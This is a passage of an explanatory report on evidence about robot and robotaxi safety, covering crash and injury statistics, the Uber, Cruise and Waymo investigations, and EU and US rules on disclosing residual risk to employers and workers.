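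Between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, Zoox reported five crashes with injuries and May Mobility reported two, some with a safety driver on board, according to Understanding AI. Tesla reported none in that period, after two in July 2025, but it redacts almost everything important in its reports. Tesla's zero is hard to interpret without knowing how far its cars drove. The upper bound on its injury crash rate would be 3 per million miles if they had driven 1 million miles, barely below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.25 for Austin, and 0.3 per million miles if they had driven 10 million.

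China has fleets on a similar scale to Waymo's. Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. The Chinese government does not publish crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove public posts about crashes. One incident still attracted attention abroad. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A long record of separate, minor crashes would not help predict a fault that stops a whole fleet at once.

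### Deaths and severe injuries from workplace robots

Workplace records are much sparser. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the national census of fatal work injuries for descriptions that mentioned robots and found 41 deaths in 26 years. About 83% involved stationary robots. In 78% of cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

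These deaths fit the traditional picture of robot danger, in which somebody enters a fenced area to fix a machine and it moves. Most industrial robots of that period repeated programmed movements. The study is good evidence that maintenance needs a reliable way to isolate a robot from its power supply, but it provides little evidence about robots that choose their own path through an aisle full of people. A keyword search also misses any death whose description uses another word for the machine.

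Severe injuries are more common. US employers have to report any work accident in which somebody loses a limb, a finger or an eye, or is admitted to hospital as an in-patient. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 accidents involving robots in the reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

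Mobile robots tend to hit people low down, which supports putting a scanner near the floor and padding the edges at shin height. But the accident counts can't show whether mobile or stationary robots are more dangerous, because they don't account for hours worked. If stationary robots worked ten times as many hours as mobile ones, the mobile robots would have had more than four times as many accidents per hour. The counts are also incomplete, because the published reports leave out many states that run their own workplace-safety programmes.

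The reports also have no field for the type of software. If an employer writes that a robot "moved unexpectedly", the cause could have been a worn switch, a colleague pressing start or a neural network that failed to recognise a person. The reports therefore don't show whether all 77 accidents involved conventional programs or a fair number involved learned components.

### Injury rates in robotised warehouses

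Warehouse studies do have a measure of exposure, but it is the hours people work. The standard US injury rate is

rate = injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

where 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. The rate covers every recordable injury on the site, including back strain and sore wrists, whether or not a robot was nearby.

*How Amazon hid its safety crisis* (Evans, 2020), an investigation for the news organisation Reveal, used internal Amazon records and found that the rate of serious injury between 2016 and 2019 was more than 50% higher in warehouses with robots than in those without. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that robots in Amazon's warehouses were associated with about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones.

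These findings conflict less than they seem to. If a warehouse has 2 severe and 4 lesser injuries per 100 workers, applying the second study's percentages gives 1.2 severe and 7.1 lesser injuries. The total rises from 6 to 8.3 even though severe injuries fall. Reveal counted injuries as "serious" if they led to restricted duties or time off, so its count probably included some milder cases.

A likely explanation is that the robots changed the work. When they bring shelves to the picker, the picker walks less but repeats the same reaching and lifting movements, often at a faster pace. This can damage a picker's shoulder even if no robot touches anyone. A safety scanner would not prevent such injuries, and a test of whether the robot stops for people would not reveal them. An employer needs the broad injury rate to measure the full effect of its robots, but a manufacturer can't use that rate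 to work out how often its robots hit people.

### What the missing robot-hours prevent

The injury rate for a robot is the number of people it injures divided by the hours it works among people. Public US records have no usable figure for either, so they can't show whether robots with learned components injure people more or less often than conventional robots do. A rise in the number of accidents could mean that robots were becoming more dangerous or only that there were more of them, and a fall could come from better reporting of what counts as a robot.

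A single company with good records would still have difficulty measuring its injury rate. The 100 warehouse robots in the earlier example work 730,000 hours a year. If they seriously injured one person in that time, the true rate could be anywhere from one injury per 130,000 hours to one per 29 million. That range includes the example's acceptable rate of one per 10 million hours, so the operator could not tell whether its fleet met it. Several companies would have to pool their hours and injuries, and record the software version and whether a separate safeguard had operated. Without these details, a vision system could fail every day without being noticed because a working scanner prevented injuries.

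Humanoids have even less of a record. If one injures a factory worker, the employer records the case in its ordinary injury log, where it can be identified only if the person writing the entry mentions the robot. Most working humanoids are also in trials or restricted areas, so a low injury count would partly reflect how few people come near them.

Pavement delivery robots meet many more bystanders, but they generally fall outside the federal crash-reporting system, which covers vehicles on public roads. If a company reported a million deliveries without a serious injury, and the average trip were a mile, the upper bound would be 3 serious injuries per million miles, about 14 times Waymo's benchmark rate for serious crashes by human drivers. The true rate is very probably lower, because these robots are light and move at about walking pace, but the delivery record would add little evidence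 for that.

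## What accident investigations found that tests had missed

Crash totals show how often machines hurt people but rarely why. Investigators with access to a vehicle's logs can sometimes work out what its software did to within a hundredth of a second, as they did after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and after a Cruise robotaxi dragged one in 2023. Federal investigators are now examining why Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses. Each company's cars had driven more than half a million miles before the failure came to light.

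### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that looks for the causes of transport accidents and does not assign blame.

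Uber's test cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Even if no one had died in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would have been about 5 per million miles, nearly 500 times the US average. Uber had no warning from earlier incidents either. It had recorded 37 in 18 months of automated driving across all its test sites. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

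The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was early enough to stop:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Label changes to "other", with no predicted movement |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | Label alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Label changes to "bicycle" |
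| 1.5 | 43.8 | Label returns to "other"; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Software labels her a bicycle in the car's path and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Alarm sounds and software starts a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator turns the steering wheel |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, which were evidence that the woman was crossing the road. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently labelled that person a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label. It is unclear how much a learned component contributed to the changing labels, but discarding the earlier positions was a design decision.

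Uber's software designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block, although people at the company knew that this happens. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians on test drives, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for these encounters.

Uber also included the one-second pause deliberately, to prevent violent braking for false alarms. The software paused whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard or very sudden braking. It then braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision entirely, not if it would just make the impact less severe.

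Removing the pause alone would have helped only a little, because the car was about 22 metres away when the pause began and the software could increase its braking only gradually. If the car had begun braking at once, it would have hit at about 35 miles per hour, according to a rough calculation that ignores any delay in the brakes. Under the less restrictive limit that Uber adopted later, the same calculation gives about 23 miles per hour.

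The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could have acted as a separate safeguard. Uber's set-up switched it off whenever the experimental software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre repeated the crash on a test track with a dummy. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

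The operator was the last safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Its cameras had recorded 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.

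Research cited by the NTSB shows that people monitor automation poorly, and do worse when it rarely fails. A human supervisor may therefore become less reliable as the software improves.

Uber stopped all road testing after the crash. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop, with a top speed of 25 miles per hour, two operators per car and Volvo's emergency braking left on. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it no longer paused before braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a revised version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The simulation is good evidence that Uber fixed this failure, but it provides little information about failures nobody has seen yet.

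### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

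According to Cruise, this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. That record was too short to show that its cars were safer for pedestrians than human drivers. At the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, drivers would injure an average of one or two pedestrians over that distance, and none about 18% of the time.

Cruise (2024) published the results of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors. The firm did not interview regulators, and Cruise blacked out parts of the technical analysis. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the same material and is more critical of the car's design.

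Exponent traced the dragging to the software's mistake about where the car had hit the woman. The software located the impact from the last tracked positions of nearby objects, but by then the car's body hid most of her from the laser sensors that the software relied on. Only one raised leg was in view, and the software registered a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, whereas a frontal one would have triggered an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify its position as a suitable place to stop.

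A camera on the left side of the car showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software did not identify them. The car stopped after 20 feet only because her body was holding back one of its wheels, which the software treated as a mechanical problem. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no broken part and no software fault in the ordinary sense. Pulling over after a collision is supposed to reduce risk, and engineers call the resulting safe stop a "minimal risk condition". The design assumed that the software would locate any injured person before the car moved.

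Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her initially. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, but Koopman cites Exponent's statement in the same analysis that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided her. She was then about 6.6 metres ahead, and the car was travelling at 8.2 metres per second. Braking at 0.9 g, it would have needed about 3.8 metres to stop, which left a third of a second to react. The software took about half a second to send a braking command. Exponent puts the average human reaction to an expected hazard at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, so a person who began to react only at that moment would also have hit her.

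Koopman's stronger point is about the seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman. While she was walking through its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because a learned component had predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left the car less room to react when the Nissan hit her. The software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it had no function for considering a crash between two other road users. The car did not slow down after the Nissan hit her, although nearly three seconds passed before it hit her too.

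Outsiders learned about the dragging more slowly than Cruise's employees did. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still moving, and one later recalled seeing and hearing the bumps. More than 100 employees knew by the next morning. In meetings that day, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event for officials but didn't mention the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

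California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it had heard about the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). In 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise for the incomplete reports, rather than for the crash, and required a plan for better reporting. Cruise also checked its older crash reports and amended four of them, according to NHTSA.

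### Waymo and school buses, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car failed to stop properly for a school bus in Georgia. Texas, for example, requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stop signals because children may be crossing the road. A car that passes the bus without hitting anyone does not appear in a crash rate, so Waymo's low rate of injury crashes did not reveal this problem.

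Waymo traced its cars' illegal passing of school buses to software that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It updated the cars by 17 November and said they now handled these situations better than human drivers. The Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after the update. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the district counted 19 incidents since the start of the school year, including one moments after a student had crossed in front of the car. In December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles to cover the update it had already installed.

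The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a later incident, in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

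The immediate error was human, but the design allowed one wrong answer from the assistant to override the vehicle's correct stop. Nobody has established publicly whether a learned component failed to recognise the signals or why the assistant gave that answer. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

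In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which is based on the agency's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the November 2025 update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

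The update did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. Waymo has driven more miles since September 2025 than in all the years before, so most incidents could have happened after the update even if each encounter with a bus had become safer. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, and nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars met. Without those numbers, outsiders can't check whether the update helped, or whether Waymo's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, a claim its chief safety officer repeated in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

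School officials had their own evidence because buses in Austin carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arms. Warehouses and pavements may have no equivalent, so similar violations by other robots could go unnoticed until somebody is hurt.

### Four kinds of missed cause

The failures had several causes, which call for different tests:

| Cause | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
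| Situation nobody listed | None found | Person thrown from the next lane | None found |
| Listed situation handled wrongly | Person crossing away from a crosswalk | Person walking through the car's lane | Stopped school bus |
| Harmful response after a first impact | None found | Driving on with a person underneath | No impact |
| Failure of supervision or organisation | Distracted operator; Volvo's braking switched off | Car moved before remote staff could step in; incomplete reports | Wrong answer from remote assistant |

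Before the Uber crash, the company already trained its operators for people crossing mid-block, but its software made no allowance for them. Checking the software against the training syllabus could have exposed the gap, as could a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle. School buses are an even more obvious item for a test list. As early as 2018, Uber gave its operators a stopped school bus as an example of something worth recording.

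Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance before it moves. This rule would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco if the remote staff had recognised that the woman was under the car. Cruise employees called the situation an "insane hypothetical", but the rule does not require anyone to foresee how a person might end up under a car.

Testers can look for harmful responses after an impact by letting the test continue. A trial that ends when a car hits a dummy would not have revealed Cruise's problem. The warehouse robot from earlier sections needs a similar test, because a picker it has knocked over may be lying too close for its sensors to detect. The tester could place a dummy against the chassis or partly under it and check that the robot stays still.

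Developers can also measure how reliable their human supervisors are. Suppose, with invented figures, that remote assistants answer 20,000 questions about school buses a year and get one in 200 wrong. If every wrong answer tells a car to go, then 100 times a year a car will drive past a bus it should have waited for, and a test of the car alone would miss all of these errors.

Two of the companies had weakened a protective stop. Uber delayed braking because of false alarms, and Koopman suspects that Cruise's cars pulled over so readily because the company had been heavily criticized for cars that blocked traffic. Developers notice false alarms and blocked streets every day, but the danger from a missing stop may not appear in years of testing. So before removing or delaying a stop, developers need to look specifically for the rare cases in which it would protect someone.

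Workplace robot accidents are harder to classify. The NTSB investigates transport accidents, so its remit doesn't cover a factory humanoid or a warehouse arm. The maintenance deaths in the federal records suggest organisational failures, but the role of learned software in workplace robot accidents is unknown. Its role will also be unknown when any humanoid or delivery robot injures someone if nobody preserves and examines the robot's logs.

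### Single accidents and average safety

An investigation can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how often it happens. A death rate based only on Uber's Tempe route would be misleading, because the only reason to single out that route is that somebody died there. Uber's cars drove 560,000 miles on it, and one death in that distance is more than 160 times the US death rate per mile. Uber also tested on four other routes around Tempe and in four other cities, and including those miles would lower the rate by an unknown amount.

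Investigators also choose cases for what they might reveal, not because they are typical, so the choice of a case does not show how common such events are. For example, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the NTSB was investigating both a school bus incident without a crash and a collision with a pedestrian.

A serious objection is that vivid accidents can turn people against machines that are safer on average. Cruise's chief executive made a similar argument when he decided to keep the cars on the road after the dragging. He called the accident an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the company's overall record. Koopman thinks Cruise should have stopped the fleet.

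The objection is strong when the average is well established, as it is for Waymo's injury crashes, and the decision is whether to allow a fleet at all. If a city banned Waymo's cars because of the school bus incidents and passengers went back to ordinary cars, more people would probably get hurt. Cruise could not make the same argument with much confidence, because five million miles of driving showed little about its risk to pedestrians.

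However, a low average injury rate is a poor reason to leave a known fault in place. A careless human driver endangers the people near one car, while a software fault can affect every car in a fleet. A fault that injured one child per 50 million miles would add only 3% to Waymo's rate of injury crashes, but at the distance the fleet was covering in spring 2026, it would injure about four children a year. The yearly number of injury crashes varies by more than that through chance alone, so the overall rate would not reveal the fault.

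## What deployers and workers are told about the remaining risk

Uber's operators knew that pedestrians crossed the road in the middle of a block, but the car's software didn't account for this. Conversely, the engineers who trained a warehouse robot's camera network may know that it often misses crouching people, while the picker crouching in its path does not. That information has to pass from the manufacturer to the integrator and then to the employer before it reaches the picker, and any of them can leave it out.

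### What the manufacturer has to write down

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Like ISO, it sets out three steps for the designer: safe design, safeguarding and, last, information for users. The instructions must describe the risks that remain after the first two steps, the protective measures the user has to take and, where necessary, how to train operators. Sales literature may not contradict the instructions on health and safety.

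The regulation does not specify how precisely manufacturers must describe residual risk. If noise at a workstation exceeds 70 decibels, however, they must state the level, its uncertainty, the measurement method and what the machine was doing at the time. The regulation requires nothing comparable for a camera that fails to detect people. The warehouse robot's manual could therefore give the noise level with a margin of error but state only that the vision system may not detect everyone.

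An employer can't plan much around a vague warning. If a warehouse robot's manual stated how often the robot fails to detect people crouching behind pallets, and how many trials that figure is based on, the employer could keep the robot out of an aisle while staff restock the lower shelves. The manufacturer may well have such results, but they belong in a technical file that it keeps for the authorities. The regulation gives the buyer no right to see that file.

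Information can also be lost before it reaches the employer. A robot arm sold without a gripper or a defined task usually counts as "partly completed machinery", so it comes with assembly instructions rather than instructions for use. The integrator who turns it into a working application becomes the manufacturer of the finished machine and writes the employer's instructions. If the arm's maker trained its vision software mainly on people standing upright and didn't tell the integrator, the integrator cannot pass that information on to the employer.

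The European Union's machinery rules also cover "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer has to assess hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way, and the machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space. Where relevant, it must also be able to tell operators what it is about to do. An outside body has to assess any self-evolving software that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before delivery. The similar phrase in ISO's draft is unclear in the same way.

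Updates can also make the instructions out of date. The regulation defines instructions for use as information the manufacturer provides when a machine goes on the market or into service. A later change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned it. A manufacturer that plans to retrain its network every month could therefore leave a customer with a manual describing a network the robot no longer uses. The machine must identify its installed safety software on request, so the employer can at least find out that the version has changed.

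### Which robots count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, describe two ways a robot's software can fall into that class. The software can be a product, or a safety component of one, if product law requires an outside body to assess that product. It can also have a use listed in the act, such as allocating tasks to workers or monitoring them (DLA Piper, *The Digital AI Omnibus*, 2026).

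The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. The act now defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or other non-safety purposes doesn't count.

A network that steers a 400-kilogram robot around people would probably qualify as a safety component, because its failure could hurt someone. The condition that it require an outside assessment is harder to meet. Under the Machinery Regulation, that requirement applies most clearly to self-evolving software that performs a safety function. If the warehouse robot relies on its laser scanner for protection, the manufacturer can argue that the camera network performs no safety function, and the robot then probably falls outside the high-risk class. That is reasonable for collisions,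 because the scanner reduces that risk. But it also means the manufacturer doesn't have to disclose anything extra about dangers the scanner can't detect, such as the robot setting down a bucket of water beside electrical equipment.

The omnibus also exempted machinery from the act's high-risk rules, which would have applied to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Sidley's *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption* notes that medical devices did not get the same treatment. Driverless cars were already outside the direct rules because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval.

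| AI system | Do the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly? |
|---|---|
| Self-evolving safety software in a factory or warehouse robot | No; machinery equivalents due by 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in a robot that is a medical device | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Driving software in a robotaxi | No; vehicle rules apply |
| Software that allocates tasks to workers or monitors them | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
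| Learned steering in a robot protected by a conventional scanner | Probably not high-risk |

KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, says in its notice *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery change came late and remained contentious for a long time. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, objected in its *Q&A* (2026) that manufacturers had to comply with both the AI Act and their own sector's rules. Officials of the European Trade Union Confederation reply in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* that the act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that machinery now faces a "two-year limbo". Much of that wait would have happened anyway, because the omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI in other products to the same date, a year later than first planned.

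The union officials imagine a forklift whose automatic braking fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but afterwards has no record that could explain the failure. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on the decisions of their safety software. Manufacturers will have to ensure that the data are kept for a year. However, the regulation limits the use of these records to showing the authorities, on request, that the machine complies. It gives neither the driver nor a safety representative access to them.

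### What the AI Act would tell employers and workers

Article 9 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's official online text, requires a provider to reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to a level "judged to be acceptable". (The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.) The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the article gives no figure or confidence level. One provider could therefore require 30,000 attempts without a failure and another only 50, and both could record the remaining risk in their files as "judged to be acceptable".

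The European Commission's *Article 13* would give the employer more information than the Machinery Regulation alone. The provider's instructions must state the accuracy the deployer can expect, the known circumstances that could reduce it, and the foreseeable circumstances in which using the system could endanger health or safety. For the warehouse robot, the instructions could include a missed-detection rate and a warning about people who crouch.

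Workers are entitled to much less information than deployers. Paragraph 7 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives, before using a high-risk system at work, that they will be subject to it. Employers don't have to disclose the system's residual risk under this paragraph. The notice could be one sentence: "Robots with high-risk AI will start work in aisles 4 to 9 on Monday." Even if the employer has the missed-detection rate in a manual, paragraph 7 wouldn't oblige it to share the figure.

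Even this short notice will not apply to most robots. The requirements that the Commission must carry over into machinery law include those in Articles 9 and 13, but not those in Article 26. A fleet's management software could still trigger the notice if it allocates tasks to individual pickers or monitors their performance. The pickers might then be notified about that software but not about the software that steers heavy robots past them.

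Workers have other rights, however. The AI Act leaves in place employers' existing duties to inform and consult workers, as the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 92* shows. Two older directives matter more for physical danger. The 1989 Framework Directive on safety and health at work requires employers to give workers the information they need about the risks of their jobs. The 2009 directive on work equipment extends this to dangerous equipment nearby, even if the worker never uses it, so a picker who works near the robot is entitled to hear about its dangers. But if the manufacturer has not disclosed a weakness, the employer may not learn of it until something goes wrong.

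The omnibus also weakened a general duty that has applied since February 2025. Employers had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who operate AI systems knew enough about them. Now they have to take measures to support that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Employers' duties in the United States

The general duty clause of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, and its robot chapter, described earlier, is guidance rather than law. The general duty is mainly to control hazards, and an employer can violate it even if every worker knew about them.

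Disclosure has some legal force because, to enforce the clause, OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard. Once a manufacturer has told a warehouse that its robot often misses crouching people, the employer can hardly claim ignorance. If the manufacturer says nothing, the employer may have a defence, and the weakness may become known only in a lawsuit after somebody is hurt.

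The rules for hazardous chemicals offer a stronger model. Under OSHA's hazard communication standard, the supplier of a hazardous solvent must provide a safety data sheet. The employer must make the sheet available to workers who may be exposed and train them about the danger. A robot's learned component has no equivalent sheet, but one could list its known blind spots, the number of trials and the software version they apply to.

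Some states go further. California, for example, requires employers to train workers whenever new equipment brings a new hazard or the employer learns of a previously unrecognised one. This rule is older than modern AI but suits it well, because a software update can introduce a hazard without visibly changing the robot.

Newer state measures on AI at work mostly concern employment decisions. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to notify employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required written notice of similar systems, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Neither measure was designed to make employers explain how a robot could injure someone.

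### The Figure AI lawsuit

All of these duties depend on what the manufacturer discloses, and a lawsuit against the US humanoid maker Figure AI concerns what the company allegedly knew. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, filed the suit in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also claims that it had rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

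Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports Gruendel's allegation that he warned executives the company's robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Figure has called his allegations false and said it dismissed him for poor performance. Mike Kalil's blog post *'Skull-Cracking Force'* summarises the complaint, which alleges that Figure's F.02 robot produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold in impact tests. The complaint also alleges that the robots could not reliably detect people nearby and had not completed the safety certification needed for fully autonomous operation.

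These are claims in a court filing, and no court appears to have ruled on them by early December 2026, so they do not prove that the robots were unsafe or that Figure fired Gruendel for raising concerns.

The alleged force figure, if correct, would describe how severe a blow could be but not how likely one is. It would still be useful, because an employer who knew that a robot could break a skull could keep people out of reach until there was good evidence that the robot detects them and stops in time. Outsiders heard about the alleged test results because a dismissed employee went to court, which is not a dependable way for deployers to learn about a hazard.

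### Whether information prevents injuries

Public records can't show whether robots injure well-informed workers less often, because they record neither robot-hours nor what workers had been told. The best available evidence comes from studies of safety training in other kinds of work. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) examined 22 randomised trials and found strong evidence that training changes how workers behave, but too little evidence to tell whether it reduces injuries or illness.

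How workers are trained also affects how much they learn. *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods* (2006), by Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, pooled 95 studies with nearly 21,000 participants. The most engaging methods, such as hands-on practice, improved knowledge and skills about three times as much as the least engaging ones, such as lectures and pamphlets. More engaging training was also associated with fewer accidents and injuries, though most of the studies were not randomised. Pickers would probably learn more from watching the robot fail to detect a crouching dummy than from reading about it in a manual.

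A warning's value depends heavily on how specific it is. In the invented example from the first section, the robot has 0.001 expected collisions a year with standing workers and 0.02 with workers crouching behind pallets. A general warning that makes everyone slightly more careful might reduce both by 10%, lowering the total from 0.021 to about 0.019. A warning about crouching that persuades workers to do it half as often would lower the total by almost half, to 0.011.

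Even a specific warning has to reach people and change what they do. Suppose that 80% of workers attend the briefing, 70% of those remember it when it matters, 60% of those act on it, and acting on it prevents half of the injuries. The briefing would then prevent about 17% of injuries. Lowering the machine's top speed makes collisions milder whether or not workers attended the briefing.

People may also trust a robot despite what they know about it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide 26 volunteers to a room, then staged a fire alarm with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot's directions in the apparent emergency, although it had just guided half of them badly. The experiment was small and involved an unfamiliar emergency rather than daily work. But if seeing a robot fail doesn't make people cautious, a written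 description of the failure may not either.

In daily work, by contrast, workers get too much experience of nothing going wrong. If the warehouse robot sounded an alert every time it passed a worker, it would sound about 10,000 alerts a year, or nearly 480,000 for each expected collision. Workers would be right to think that almost every alert was unimportant, and many would stop noticing them. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to avoid overloading operators with information. An alert that sounded only when a worker was crouching nearby would be much more useful, but the robot is prone to missing crouching workers and would have to detect them to sound it.

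Even people who know an instruction well may ignore it, as some of Uber's test operators did with the phone rule. EU law provides for cases where disclosure fails. If residual risks keep causing similar serious accidents, the European Union can make outside assessment mandatory for that category of machinery, even if the manufacturer expected training or protective equipment to reduce those risks. This rule is sensible because repeated injuries suggest that the manufacturer needs to change the machine rather than the instructions. But regulators need accident data to use the rule, and injury reports for robots are too sparse for them to spot a pattern quickly.

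### Consent, refusal and blame

Workers have a fair claim to know about residual risk, even if telling them prevents few injuries, because they bear a risk that their employer accepted. A picker who knows about the crouching problem can ask for another aisle, raise the matter with a union or look for another job.

The legal right to refuse the work is much narrower. US rules protect workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, if the danger is too urgent to wait for an inspection. The EU's Framework Directive protects workers who leave their post in serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. The danger from a robot that might hit a crouching worker once in a thousand encounters would seldom meet either test. Information about residual risk is therefore more useful to workers for negotiating how the job is done than for refusing it.

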